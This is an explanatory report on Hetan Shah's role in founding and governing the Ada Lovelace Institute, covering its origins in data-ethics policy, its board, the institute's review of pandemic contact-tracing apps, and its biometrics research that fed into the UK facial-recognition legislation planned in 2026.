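# Hetan Shah's Role in the Ada Lovelace Institute

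## What is the Ada Lovelace Institute, and how did Hetan Shah help to found it?

The Ada Lovelace Institute is a British research body that studies how data and artificial intelligence (AI) affect people and society. Its mission is to make data and AI work for people and society. The Nuffield Foundation, an independent charitable trust that funds research on social policy, founded it in 2018 with partner organisations. It is named after Ada Lovelace, a nineteenth-century mathematician who was arguably one of the first computer scientists. When the Nuffield Foundation announced the institute, it promised "an independent voice" that would speak for the public interest and belong to neither government nor industry. One of the institute's methods is public deliberation, in which a small, varied group of citizens hears evidence, discusses it over several sessions and makes recommendations.

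Hetan Shah was Executive Director of the Royal Statistical Society (RSS), the professional body for British statisticians and data analysts, from 2011 to 2019. He came to statistics from outside, having studied philosophy, politics and economics, and later history. Since February 2020 he has been Chief Executive of the British Academy, the national academy for the humanities and social sciences. According to *Hetan Shah, Chief Executive of the British Academy, joins DSI* (2026), the London School of Economics' announcement of his visiting professorship, Shah "helped to found" the Ada Lovelace Institute and then served as vice chair of its board.

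### The proposal for a Council of Data Ethics

The idea was modelled on the Council for Big Data, Ethics and Society, which the National Science Foundation, a US government research funder, had helped to set up. Britain had nothing like it. In November 2015 the RSS and St George's House, a centre for discussion at Windsor Castle, brought together 28 people from government, universities and companies to discuss what a British council might do. The British Academy and the publisher SAGE supported the event.

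A journal article based on the discussion appeared in 2016. It recommended that organisations holding data seek a public mandate for using it, be open at every stage, build up professional competence in data protection, and appoint champions who can answer the public's worries. The participants also wanted easier access to the government's own data and better infrastructure for it. The article backed a national Data Ethics Council and wider and deeper engagement with the public.

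Shah took the idea to Parliament within weeks. On 30 November he gave the first talk at an Oxford workshop that mapped ethical questions for the Alan Turing Institute, the new national institute for data science. The programme in the Oxford Internet Institute's *The Ethics of Data Science* (2015) shows that he spoke about care.data, a troubled attempt to bring together patients' health records in England. The next day he appeared before the Commons Science and Technology Committee, a group of MPs holding an inquiry into big data.

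The proposal came up almost by accident. In the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2015), the chair, Nicola Blackwood, asked Shah about his tweet from the Oxford workshop, which compared data to oil and predicted spills. Shah said he had only passed on another speaker's remark, but he agreed that regulation always lags behind technology. He said he hoped the Turing Institute would take a lead on ethics, and mentioned the American council. "I wonder whether the UK needs something similar," he added, and the chair moved on to privacy.

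The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *The big data dilemma*, published in February 2016, quoted the answer under Shah's name. It introduced the quotation by saying that he "saw a need for an oversight body", although he had only wondered about one. The report closed by recommending that the government establish a Council of Data Ethics within the Turing Institute to address the legal and ethical difficulties of balancing privacy, anonymisation, security and public benefit.

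Ministers accepted the recommendation in April 2016 and expected the council to provide research and "thought leadership" on data science across all sectors, according to Robertson (2016) in *Cabinet Office backs calls for clearer ethics framework on big data*. UKAuthority's *Government plans Council of Data Science Ethics* reported that the government had agreed to the council but was still only ready to consider how it would work. techUK, a trade association for more than 900 technology companies, welcomed the council as an opportunity for Britain to lead the world, and later became one of the institute's partners.

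### Why Shah wanted such a body

Shah's case starts from a gap in public trust. In 2014 the RSS commissioned the polling company Ipsos MORI to ask people how much they trusted various organisations, both in general and with their personal data. Shah told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that trust was always lower for data. The society called this the "data trust deficit".

Individual consent is a limited remedy with big data, because much of the value comes from linking and re-using records for purposes that nobody had in mind when they collected them. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, which the Nuffield Foundation set up in 1991, told the same inquiry that people cannot protect all their interests by consenting at the start to uses they cannot foresee, and that an organisation that merely obeys the law may still act unethically. If individual consent cannot protect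 people adequately, they also need some collective form of protection.

Shah calls the collective version a licence to operate. In *Algorithmic accountability* (2018), a paper for a Royal Society journal, he argued that algorithms could do a great deal of good but needed such a licence from the public, and that institutions would have to earn it by being trustworthy rather than ask the public to be more trusting. Most of the paper lists the work this requires. Organisations should be more transparent about their algorithms and monitor what the algorithms do. Every regulator, not only the data regulator, should pay attention to the technology. Public bodies that hold valuable data should bargain harder with private companies. Data scientists need ethics training and codes of conduct, and the country needs new deliberative bodies. In its summary of the paper, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute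 identified a further aim of pushing for systems that benefit society, whereas current practice mostly screens out harm.

The argument relies on examples of what happens when institutions neglect all this. Shah has compared commercial uses of data with genetically modified food, which the British public came to question, and has warned that people could come to question these uses too without governance they find trustworthy. This comparison is only a prediction, but the care.data scheme is closer to evidence. Shah told the MPs that research data services already protected data by accrediting researchers, keeping data in secure rooms and removing names from records. He also wanted penalties for misuse, and thought care.data had missed the chance to learn from these services. The committee noted that a similar scheme in Scotland had succeeded, which suggests that the problem was how care.data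 was handled and that patients did not object to sharing data as such. In its response, which the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published in April 2016, the government conceded a past "tension" between the wish to share health data and public concern about privacy. By then the health secretary had commissioned an independent review to propose a new way for patients to opt out.

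Another case involved London's Royal Free Hospital, which had shared patient data with the AI company Google DeepMind. In evidence to a 2017 House of Lords inquiry on AI, the Royal Statistical Society cited DeepMind's own account of what went wrong. DeepMind admitted that it had underestimated both the rules on patient data and people's fears about a large technology firm working in health. It had thought of its product as a tool for clinicians, when it should also have answered to patients and the public. "We got that wrong, and we need to do better," it wrote. The RSS thought the episode showed the danger of bringing habits from lightly regulated industries, such as advertising and social media, into medicine.

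These cases show that a useful project can lose public support through carelessness, but they are weaker grounds for a new national body. On Shah's own diagnosis, the people behind care.data failed to copy existing good practice, and a better-run health service could have put that right without a council. A standing body is easier to justify where the law has not caught up and there is no good practice to copy. Somebody then has to work out what the public would accept before a project goes wrong, and no single hospital or company has much reason to pay for that work.

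Shah also favoured greater use of data. In the same session he called data sharing within government "an absolute must" and asked for the national statistics office to have a broad right of access to other departments' records, as its counterparts in Canada, New Zealand and Ireland had. In his argument, trust provides a licence to use more data, so the argument is of limited help to anyone who objects to large-scale data collection in itself.

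Shah's aim has stayed the same in his more recent statements, but his emphasis has shifted. On joining the LSE in July 2026, he said that AI would serve the public interest only with a social science perspective on it. In *We need humanities more than ever in the age of AI*, a newspaper article on AI and education, he suggests that employers will come to prize critical and creative thinking as machines take over well-defined problems. While in 2015 he was asking who should oversee the use of data, he now more often asks which kinds of expertise should inform AI, as one might expect from the head of the British Academy.

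### From the Council to the Convention

In 2017, a year after ministers accepted the Council of Data Ethics, the Conservative Party's election manifesto promised a different body, a Commission on the Use and Ethics of Data. The same year, the Royal Society and the British Academy published a joint report, *Data management and use*, which recommended a new body to steward the whole system of data governance. It also stated that the use of data should serve "human flourishing", a phrase taken up throughout the later plans.

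On the day that report came out, the Nuffield Foundation announced a five-year strategy that included a Convention on Data Ethics, its working name for what became the Ada Lovelace Institute. Nuffield was developing the plan with the Royal Society, the British Academy, the RSS and the Turing Institute. The Convention would be a deliberative body where academics, policy makers and companies could identify the main problems, discuss how to address them and propose research. Nuffield hoped to launch it in 2018.

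The Nuffield Foundation, a charity best known for education and welfare research, had its own reasons for getting involved. The industrialist Lord Nuffield created it in 1943 to advance social well-being through scientific research, and in 1956 it gave £80,000 towards one of Cambridge's early computers. In *Data science and the case for ethical responsibility*, a speech to the British Computer Society, the foundation's chief executive, Tim Gardam (2019), recounted this history and argued that the subjects it had long studied had changed. Algorithms now affect work, childhood, justice and citizens' relationship with the state, so a charity concerned with disadvantage has to study them.

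The government then announced a body of its own. The British Academy and Royal Society's *Data management and use*, a note of a seminar on the proposed steward, records that the budget of 22 November 2017 created a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. Nuffield kept its plan. In the Nuffield Foundation's *Response to the 2017 budget announcement* (2017), it welcomed the Centre and described the Convention as a complement, "upstream of government and regulation".

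### How the institute differed from the government's Centre

*Tim Gardam's speech to TechUK Digital Ethics Summit* explained the division of labour soon afterwards to an audience from the technology industry. The Information Commissioner's Office would go on enforcing the law on privacy and consent, and the Centre would advise government, regulators and industry on how to respond to new technology. Both were arms of the state, and Gardam thought they could not and should not cover everything. The government wanted technology companies to thrive in Britain, and it could not alone decide what counted as a good outcome. The Convention would therefore sit outside government and be able to look further ahead.

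Its remit would therefore cover lawful uses of data and AI that could do widespread harm or good, unsettle accepted ideas of privacy, consent or ownership, or give people different rights online and offline. Gardam pictured 12 to 15 members sitting as individuals rather than delegates, a staff of about ten, and working parties on particular problems. The body would have no formal powers.

The model for the Convention was the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, which also has no powers. Gardam attributed the council's influence to this lack of powers as well as to its independence, and described it as a trusted forum where leading researchers explain their thinking to people from other disciplines and from civil society. But he acknowledged that data differs from medicine, which has a long tradition of formal ethics and a small number of institutions that scrutinise new treatments for years. A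 new use of data can go from an idea to millions of users almost at once, with no single profession to check it. This makes it harder for a council to work through early warning and persuasion, and Gardam admitted that the Convention would have to prove its worth to the people it hoped to influence.

The result was quite different from the RSS's first proposal, a Council of Data Ethics that the government would establish as a national body inside the Turing Institute. On paper, the government's Centre kept more of that design, since it was also an official source of advice. The Convention was closer to the other half of the 2016 article, which called for involving the public in the debate.

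### The launch

The Nuffield Foundation announced the Ada Lovelace Institute in March 2018, with £5 million in funding over five years. It had spent the previous six months bringing the partners together, and it named eight of them. Three were learned societies, the Royal Statistical Society, the British Academy and the Royal Society. The others were the Alan Turing Institute, techUK, the Wellcome Trust, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics and a programme of the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investor. The foundation planned to appoint a chair within a few months and have the institute fully running by the end of the year.

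The timing helped, because that month the press was full of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had allegedly misused Facebook data, and a self-driving car had killed a pedestrian for the first time. Colette Bowe, a Nuffield trustee, said that public scrutiny tends to come only after something has gone wrong, and that the institute would start conversations "before a critical incident". Shah had made a similar point about regulation to MPs in 2015.

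techUK's presence among the partners raises a question about the institute's independence from industry. Antony Walker, techUK's deputy chief executive, called digital ethics an "essential complement" to regulation and not a substitute for it, but a trade association has an interest in how much regulation its members face. The institute's funding was the safeguard. Nuffield, a charity with no products to sell, provided £5 million to cover five years, so the institute could take positions that a partner disliked.

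### In what sense was Shah a founder?

The Nuffield Foundation founded the institute in the sense that it convened the partners, wrote the plan and provided the money. In 2019, Gardam said that Nuffield had established the institute with other bodies, including the RSS.

The Royal Statistical Society (RSS) claims credit for the idea. In its 2017 evidence to the Lords, it wrote that it had "long suggested" a body of this kind, and linked its workshop to the MPs' recommendation and then to the partnership with Nuffield. The first link is well supported, since the MPs' own report quotes Shah. Nuffield's launch announcement gives some support to the second. It lists the steps that had built momentum, starting with the RSS's Data Manifesto, which dates from Shah's years in charge, followed by the MPs' report and then the academies'. But Gardam's 2017 speech credits the academies with much of the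 initial thinking, takes its model from bioethics, and mentions the RSS only in a list of partners.

An independent institute might well have appeared without the RSS, though probably later or in another form, because there was already so much activity in data ethics. At the end of 2018, the statistician David Hand wrote, "Data ethics seem to be the flavour of the month." Hand (2018), in *Right, legitimate and proper*, counted the institute as one of three new British bodies in the field, along with the government's Centre and a committee that advised the National Statistician.

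The evidence of Shah's personal role is specific but limited. He gave the talk in Oxford and the answer in Parliament, and he wrote the 2018 paper that called for new deliberative bodies. He, Gardam and Walker were among the reviewers of *Ethical and Societal Implications of Data and AI*, a research roadmap that the Nuffield Foundation paid for. The Lords evidence and the announcements of the Convention name the RSS but not Shah. The launch announcement quotes people from Nuffield, the Turing Institute, techUK and the Royal Society, but doesn't mention him. As Executive Director he very probably led the RSS's side of the talks with Nuffield, though this is inferred from his job. The LSE's phrase "helped to found" fits this evidence well, while "founder" alone would give him credit that belongs mostly to Nuffield.

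## Was Hetan Shah the institute's chair, and what did the post involve?

Shah was the institute's vice chair. He also served as interim chair from February 2020, when the first chair, Sir Alan Wilson, retired, until Dame Wendy Hall took over on 1 June. A note to the University of Southampton's *Professor Dame Wendy Hall appointed Chair of the Ada Lovelace Institute* (2020) confirms this, though it calls his regular post deputy chair.

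### Shah's posts and dates

Wilson became executive chair in September 2018, according to Computer Weekly, and led the institute during its setup. He oversaw an open recruitment for the first board, which the Nuffield Foundation appointed that December. The Nuffield Foundation's *First board members appointed to lead Ada Lovelace Institute* named four people: Shah, who was still running the RSS, the social entrepreneur Alix Dunn, the Oxford political scientist Helen Margetts and the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price. It gave Shah no special title. He had become deputy chair by the time a fifth member joined, as the Nuffield Foundation's *Azeem Azhar appointed to the board of Ada Lovelace Institute* shows.

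| Chair | Post | Period | Main job on taking the post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sir Alan Wilson | Executive chair | September 2018 to February 2020 | Alan Turing Institute |
| Hetan Shah | Interim chair | February to end of May 2020 | British Academy |
| Dame Wendy Hall | Chair | June 2020 to 2023 | University of Southampton |
| Dame Julie Maxton | Chair | From October 2023 | Royal Society |

Sources differ slightly on when Wilson left. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Our Strategy 2019–2020* lists him as executive chair "until March 2020", while the announcements of Hall's appointment put his retirement in February. Both are right if he left at the end of February. Shah would then have been interim chair for closer to three months than four.

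The end of Shah's service on the board is harder to date. Wikipedia gives 2022, but some biographies still list the post. When the foundation appointed three new members, the Centre for Technomoral Futures' *Professor Shannon Vallor appointed to Oversight Board of the Ada Lovelace Institute* named five existing members they would join, and Shah was not one of the five. The article is undated and its list also omits the chair, so it only weakly supports Wikipedia's date.

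### What the board and the director do

The main tasks the foundation gave the first board members were to lead the institute's strategic development, help secure its long-term future, and identify questions about data and AI for it to investigate. The foundation also expected them to take a leading part in exploring those questions through working groups.

The director runs the institute from day to day. In Shah's time this was Carly Kind, whose staff did the research, held workshops and published the results. The team was small, with an average of about 15 staff in 2021 and 20 in 2022, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *Annual report and financial statements 2022* (2023).

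The board has less power than the board of a separate charity. The Nuffield Foundation's website describes the institute as semi-autonomous, with its own governing structure and terms of reference, but legally part of the foundation. The foundation appoints the chair and the other members, and its accounts include the institute's staff among the foundation's employees. The foundation's trustees are therefore ultimately legally responsible for the institute, and its chair can influence its direction but does not own or control it.

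Shah's interim post was also narrower than Wilson's. Wilson had been an executive chair, building up an organisation that barely existed when he arrived. Shah took over with a director and a strategy already in place, while the foundation looked for a permanent chair. Until it found one, his job was probably to keep the board working and support Kind.

He can't have had much time for more than that, because he also became Chief Executive of the British Academy in February 2020, and the pandemic reached Britain in force a few weeks later. The academy was one of the institute's founding partners and was still working with it on data governance, so Shah had a role on both sides of that partnership. This looks like a minor conflict of interest, since the academy was not paying for the institute and neither body was selling anything. Links like this were also normal for the institute, as Wilson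 came from the Turing Institute and Maxton from the Royal Society, two other founding partners.

### The strategy for 2019 to 2020

The board's main product in these years was a strategy, which included a work plan for 2020. It starts from the belief that the benefits of data and AI must be shared justly and must improve the well-being of individuals and society. It then sets out four values:

- Agency means that people can make their own decisions about their lives, bodies and families without unwanted interference from data-driven technology.
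- Solidarity means that technology strengthens communities and improves the lives of vulnerable groups.
- Equity means that everyone shares in the social, intellectual, commercial and financial benefits, which should not go only to a powerful few.
- Diversity means that technology takes account of differences of identity, and that people have a say in the institutions that govern them.

These values can conflict. An app that warns people about infection supports solidarity, because each user gives up some information to protect others, but it threatens agency if employers or officials start to require it. The strategy does not rank the four values, so the institute had to weigh them case by case.

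The institute wanted evidence about the legal, technical, economic and social conditions under which data and AI serve social values. It also aimed to change technology companies' practices, policy and law, and to inform public debate so that people would know enough to demand change as voters or consumers. "We don't want to be a talking shop," the institute wrote, and it promised to measure the effects of its work and admit when there were none.

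Five programmes were to deliver this:

- Rethinking Data, the central one, examined how people talk about data, how organisations share and use it, and how the law regulates it. The economist Diane Coyle and the European Commission official Paul Nemitz led its working group.
- The Algorithmic State studied how data and AI affect dealings between citizens and public bodies, especially for vulnerable people.
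- Biometrics included the Citizens' Biometrics Council and an independent legal review led by Matthew Ryder QC.
- A health programme looked at data about health that people generate outside hospitals and surgeries, and at whether technology narrows or widens health inequalities.
- Sustainable AI, the least developed, was looking for partners to press companies to disclose their carbon footprint.

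The institute was also setting up JUST AI, a network of researchers on AI and ethics, with the Arts and Humanities Research Council, a public funding body.

Parts of the strategy are close to Shah's earlier arguments. One of its three questions for 2020 was how to secure a "social licence" for biometric technologies, which is nearly his phrase about a licence to operate. Another project used citizens' juries, a form of public deliberation, to ask what would be fair when the National Health Service (NHS) shares data with companies. Shah had urged public bodies to bargain harder in such deals. But these ideas were common in the field by 2019, and the strategy names no individual authors.

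### The review of contact-tracing apps

The strategy also committed the institute to being "prepared to use moments of crisis to advance change". The pandemic tested this commitment almost at once. On 12 April 2020 the health secretary, Matt Hancock, announced that the NHS was developing a contact-tracing app. Eight days later, while Shah was interim chair, the institute published *Exit through the App Store?*, a review of technologies that might help Britain leave lockdown.

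It was a rapid evidence review, meaning the staff gathered and assessed existing knowledge in weeks, whereas a full academic review can take a year or more. They drew on more than 20 experts from fields including public health, law, technology and sociology. The review covered contact-tracing apps, symptom-tracking apps and digital immunity certificates.

A contact-tracing app uses a phone's Bluetooth signal to record which other phones have been close by. If a user later reports an infection, the app alerts the people whose phones were near enough for long enough. But Bluetooth measures distance poorly and passes through walls, so the app may warn a neighbour who was never at risk. It also misses anyone without a suitable phone, including many older and poorer people, and it needs a large share of the population to take part. If it relies on self-reported symptoms, mistaken or malicious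 reports can send healthy people into isolation.

The review concluded that there was not enough evidence to justify deploying contact-tracing apps nationally immediately, and that the technical limits and social risks needed more attention first. It also questioned immunity certificates, because nobody yet knew how well infection protected people or for how long, and certificates could divide society into those free to work and travel and those who were not. It recommended that the government set up a group of independent advisers on technology in emergencies, arrange independent oversight, and pass a law strictly limiting who could use the data, for what purpose and for how long.

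The government pressed ahead and in early May began an Isle of Wight trial of an app that sent data to a central database. In June it dropped that design for a system from Apple and Google that matches contacts on users' own phones, and in September it launched the new app across England and Wales. Parliament never passed the dedicated law that the institute wanted.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Strategy 2025–28* (2025) lists the "adoption and design" of contact tracing among the things the institute has shaped. The delay and the change of design are consistent with that claim, but a simpler explanation for both is that the trial app failed to detect most iPhones, because Apple restricted how other developers' apps could use Bluetooth in the background. The review had warned that the technology was not ready and was soon proved right, but this does not show that ministers changed course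 because of the review. They did not follow the institute's advice on the law, where it was most specific.

In its *Strategy 2021–24* (2021), the Ada Lovelace Institute reported learning from its first years that intervening while a policy is still taking shape works better than trying to change an existing one. The app review is a good example of early intervention, though it also shows that an intervention eight days after a ministerial announcement can already be late.

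### How independent is the institute?

The same strategy calls independence the institute's "defining quality". The claim covers independence from industry, government and the institute's own funder, and is stronger for some of these than for others.

In *How we work with industry*, the Ada Lovelace Institute undertakes to accept no private-sector funding, do no private consultancy and sign no non-disclosure agreements. It may keep the names of participating companies secret, but it always publishes its results. It also invites companies to commission research from it, but doesn't explain how this works without payment. Presumably a company can propose a question and give the institute access, while the institute pays for the work and controls what it publishes.

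These rules allow people from industry to sit on the board. While Hetan Shah was vice chair, Azhar was also an adviser to the consultancy Accenture and to Onfido, a company that checks customers' identities partly by comparing faces. Biometrics was one of the institute's main subjects at the time. The later round of appointments included Shakir Mohamed, a research director at Google DeepMind, and Ali Shah of Accenture.

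The argument for such appointments is that a board without technical and commercial experience would struggle to judge what companies can do. The board might, however, come to choose questions its members find comfortable, which is a greater danger than a member suppressing a report. The institute's published aims show little sign of this so far. Its 2025 strategy names the "extreme concentration of market power" in a few technology companies as a core obstacle, and makes redistributing power over AI one of its four objectives.

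The institute's independence from government is also partial. The Nuffield Foundation's *Four new board members appointed to Ada Lovelace Institute* records that Chris Todd, a chief superintendent of West Midlands Police, joined the board that Shah helped to lead, although police use of facial recognition was among the issues under study. Hall sat on the AI Council, which advised the government. The institute has also received some public money. Its *Our funders* page lists the Arts and Humanities Research Council, along with two private charitable funders, Luminate and the Health Foundation.

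The Nuffield Foundation pays the institute's core costs, appoints its board and employs its staff. The foundation's *Annual Report and Financial Statements 2019* (2020) described the institute as one of two "independent bodies within the Foundation". That independence is in obvious tension with the institute's reliance on the foundation, and the institute would struggle to survive if the foundation lost interest. However, the foundation is funded by an endowment, with investments worth £498 million at the end of 2022, so it does not have to please donors. In 2022 the institute also spent about £1.1 million of outside grants alongside about £1.6 million of Nuffield's money, so roughly two-fifths of its spending that year did not depend on the foundation.

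### Leadership and funding in 2026

Gaia Marcus has been director since 2024. She previously led work on data strategy at the government's Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, according to the Centre for Science and Policy's *Gaia Marcus*. Before her, Francine Bennett, a data scientist on the institute's board, was interim director. Shah had earlier filled in as chair.

Maxton followed Hall as chair for a three-year term, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *Dame Julie Maxton appointed as Chair of the Ada Lovelace Institute*. Her term was due to end in October 2026, and it is unclear whether the foundation has extended it. In autumn 2025 she and Marcus were recruiting up to four unpaid members for what is now called the Oversight Board. The institute told applicants that the board advises the director and oversees strategy, performance and remit. This description is more modest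 than that of Shah's board, whose members were said to lead the strategy, and it suits an institute with an established staff.

In 2021 the Nuffield Foundation extended its original five-year funding for the institute to 2026, and in 2025 it announced £150 million of spending over the next five years, part of which will support the institute. According to its *2025 Annual report and financial statements* (2026), the foundation spent £2.9 million on the institute in 2025, a little under a tenth of its charitable expenditure.

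## What did the institute learn from the public about biometrics, and did it change the rules?

Biometrics are technologies that identify or classify people by features of the body or behaviour, such as the face, voice or fingerprints. The institute studied them from 2019 to 2022, mostly while Shah was on its board. It found that most people accept facial recognition for some purposes but want the law to limit it. The data regulator drew on this work when it wrote guidance. In November 2026 the government announced plans for a law similar to the one the institute had asked for, though there is little evidence that the institute's work led to those plans.

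### The 2019 survey

Police in London and South Wales had been testing live facial recognition, software that compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist in real time. Over five days in July 2019, the polling company YouGov surveyed 4,109 people aged 16 and over online across the UK. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Beyond face value* (2019) shows that their answers depended heavily on who would be using the technology.

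| User | Would permit it, given safeguards | Uncomfortable with it |
|---|---|---|
| Police | 70% in criminal investigations, 49% in day-to-day policing | 29% |
| Schools | 6% for monitoring pupils' expressions and behaviour | 67% |
| Shops | 7% for tracking shoppers | 77% |
| Employers | 4% for judging job applicants' mood and personality | 76% |

Support was much lower for police using live facial recognition at events such as football matches and carnivals, where it scans everyone who walks past, than for police using facial recognition to identify suspects in footage from crime scenes.

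Few respondents took an extreme position. Most opposed a ban on police use (65%), but most also wanted the government to restrict it to specific circumstances (55%). When asked whether police should be able to use the technology in public spaces "provided it helps reduce crime", 71% agreed, but this wording assumes a benefit that critics dispute. People from ethnic minorities were somewhat less comfortable with police use than the general public (61% compared with 67%), though only 236 of them took part.

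Only 53% said they knew anything about the technology beyond the fact that it was in use. Of those comfortable with police use, 18% gave its accuracy as a reason, yet the institute noted that more than 90% of matches in British police trials had been reported as incorrect. A system can be right about almost every face and still produce mostly false alarms. If 10,000 people pass a camera, ten of them are on the watchlist, and the software wrongly flags one in a hundred of the others, it will raise about 100 false alerts and at most ten correct ones.

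### The Citizens' Biometrics Council

Paul Wiles, the Biometrics Commissioner until 2020, thought that public sentiment "is not best read from simple public opinion surveys" and that people should hear the evidence and debate it before giving their views. The institute therefore set up the Citizens' Biometrics Council, which asked members of the public to deliberate on what is or isn't acceptable in the use of biometrics.

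According to *The Citizens' Biometrics Council* (Peppin, 2021), the institute planned for a council of 60 members, 30 from the Bristol area and 30 from the Manchester area. A market research agency chose people who differed in age, gender, ethnicity, disability, work, social background and attitudes to data, and the institute paid them for each workshop. Some withdrew because of the pandemic, and the institute found some replacements. In the end, 50 people took part in most of the workshops.

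Each group was to meet for three weekends. Members considered news articles, academic research, policy papers and companies' descriptions of their products, then questioned speakers and discussed the issue with the help of facilitators. The speakers included the Metropolitan Police, the data regulator, firms that sell the technology and Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against it. The institute also held separate workshops for people from ethnic minorities, LGBTQI+ people and disabled people. These groups advised on what the Council should discuss and later commented on its findings, and at least one person from each sat on the Council.

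When the first lockdown began in March 2020, the Bristol group had finished two weekends and the Manchester group one. The institute first hoped to resume in person, but completed the work over Zoom in September and October, in sessions of up to two hours. Members could no longer sketch ideas together on paper, but some found it easier to attend or speak from home, and more experts could join for a short slot. The whole process took 60 hours.

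In the last workshop, small groups drafted about 30 recommendations. The institute sorted them into three broad demands: more comprehensive law, an independent body to oversee biometrics, and minimum standards that a technology must meet before anyone deploys it. Shah was one of six people who reviewed the report. The others included a Metropolitan Police official and Ed Bridges, who had taken South Wales Police to court over facial recognition.

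Members heard that several regulators shared responsibility for biometrics, with overlaps and gaps between them. They also worried about who decides which faces go on a watchlist, and one wondered whether going to climate protests in London would be enough to put someone on one. In response, one group recommended a single independent body that would license uses of biometrics and have "some teeth", like the regulator of Britain's financial firms.

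At first the institute thought creating a new regulator might add to the confusion. In 2021 it suggested giving the powers to the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, a post the government was forming by merging two others. By June 2022 ministers were considering moving that post's duties to the data regulator, and the institute asked for a new national regulator after all. It wanted this regulator to publish a register of public-sector uses of biometrics and have an ombudsperson for complaints.

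### The Ryder Review

Alongside the Council, the institute commissioned a legal review from the barrister Matthew Ryder. A parliamentary committee had called for an independent review in July 2019, and the institute stepped in after the government had not replied for six months. Ryder (2022), in *The Ryder Review*, looked at the law in England and Wales and found it unfit for purpose in several ways:

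- Data protection law gives biometric data its strongest protection only when someone uses the data to identify a particular person. Software that scans a face to guess at mood or personality may escape those rules.
- Human rights and equality law mostly lets people sue after a breach and does little to prevent one.
- Oversight was so fragmented that police forces did not know whom to ask for advice.

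Human rights law also fails to cover private companies adequately, as the institute pointed out in its summary of the review.

Ryder gave particular weight to Bridges's case. In 2019 the High Court had dismissed the claim and called the legal regime adequate, according to Statewatch's *UK court rules police use of facial recognition is legal*. The Court of Appeal reversed this in August 2020. It held that the police had a common law power to use live facial recognition, but that South Wales Police had used it unlawfully. The rules left individual officers too much discretion over where to use it and whom to look for, which breached the right to private life. Ryder was surprised that some witnesses, including government ministers, thought the court had ruled in favour of the police.

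The review made ten recommendations. The main one was a new statute covering public and private bodies, designed to apply to future technologies and to software that classifies people as well as software that identifies them. Ryder also wanted a binding code of practice for live facial recognition, with all public use of the technology suspended until both the statute and the code were in place. A national ethics board would advise public bodies, and any body that rejected the advice would have to publish its reasons before going ahead.

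Ryder had meant to give companies equal attention, but they were less willing to take part. His review therefore deals mainly with the public sector, and he calls for more research on companies' use of biometrics.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Countermeasures* (2022), the companion policy report, combined the review with the Council's findings and went further than Ryder in two ways. The institute wanted its regulator to approve many uses in advance, whereas Ryder's ethics board would only advise. The regulator would first check that a system was accurate and scientifically valid, then decide whether its benefits justified the harm to individuals and society. The institute also wanted to suspend not only live facial recognition but any system that picks people out of a crowd in places open to the public, along with many systems that classify people.

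### The case for the technology

Police argue that facial recognition finds dangerous people whom officers would otherwise miss. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) reports that fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, led to 173 arrests in about six months, including suspects wanted for rape and kidnap. Overall crime in the area was 10.5% lower than in the previous year. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police stopped 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their conditions.

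The arrests are good evidence that the cameras find wanted people. The fall in crime is weaker evidence, because the Home Office gives no comparison with similar areas without cameras. Neither figure addresses the Council's concerns about who goes on a watchlist and what happens to people the software wrongly flags.

Police officers disagreed about whether legislation was needed. Lindsey Chiswick of the Metropolitan Police told Ryder that guidance would be enough. Chris Todd, the West Midlands officer who also joined the institute's board, favoured legislation because officers had to apply laws written before the technology was common. Ministers told Ryder that they too wanted a legal framework, but were vague about how to create it. They thought that winning the 2019 election had already given them public approval, because their manifesto mentioned biometrics. This is a much looser idea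 of consent than Shah's licence to operate, which institutions have to earn.

### From the review to the 2026 plans

The government neither suspended live facial recognition nor passed a law in response to the review. The College of Policing had published detailed guidance in March 2022, but forces could choose whether to follow it. In May 2025 the institute's policy briefing, *An eye on the future*, argued that the rules were still an inadequate patchwork and again called for legislation and an independent regulator.

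The Home Office opened a consultation on a new legal framework in December 2025. By then few people defended the existing law. The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism and State Threat Legislation agreed in *Response to Biometrics Consultation 2025/6* (2026) that the law gave confidence to neither the police nor the public. Big Brother Watch complained in its *Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) that facial recognition had spread through police forces and businesses without specific legislation. The ICO, the data regulator, took a milder view in *Information Commissioner’s response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026), supporting responsible police use and asking for data protection law to remain central.

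The government announced its plans on 4 November 2026. The table sets them against what Ryder and the institute had asked for in 2022.

| Proposal in 2022 | Government plan in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| A new statute on biometrics | A statutory framework for law enforcement and other public bodies |
| A single, stronger regulator | An independent body that takes over existing oversight roles and can seek court injunctions |
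| A binding code for police | A statutory code, written in consultation with the new body |
| The same statute for private companies | A separate legal code for businesses |
| Approval or expert advice before use | Independent testing for bias, with no mention of prior approval |
| A pause until the law is in place | No pause, and £11 million to triple the number of police vans with live facial recognition |

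The plans include a code for businesses, even though the consultation had concentrated on law enforcement. Page, in *Two cameras, two rules*, had criticised that focus and argued that police and private operators should meet the same standards, which two codes may not achieve. The plans also leave out Scotland, where most policing is devolved. Scotland already has its own commissioner and a statutory code, which Ryder held up as a model.

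Much remains undecided. In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans but asked how the law would define necessary and proportionate use, who would enforce the rules on businesses, and whether the new body would have enough money. The measures are to form part of a Police Reform Bill, which the government had not yet introduced in Parliament when Webster wrote on 17 November. Eight days later, the Home Affairs Committee opened a separate investigation into police technology (*New inquiry*, 2026).

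### Can 50 people speak for the public?

The Council was too small to represent the public statistically, and the institute never claimed that it did. Peppin argues that a group this small should reflect the variety of views in a population, but not necessarily their proportions. On this account, a survey measures how many people hold an opinion, while deliberation explores why they hold it and what they recommend once they know more. The Bristol and Manchester groups met separately and raised much the same themes, which suggests that the results did not depend on a few forceful individuals. Most survey respondents also wanted limits on police use, which is consistent with the Council's demand for legislation.

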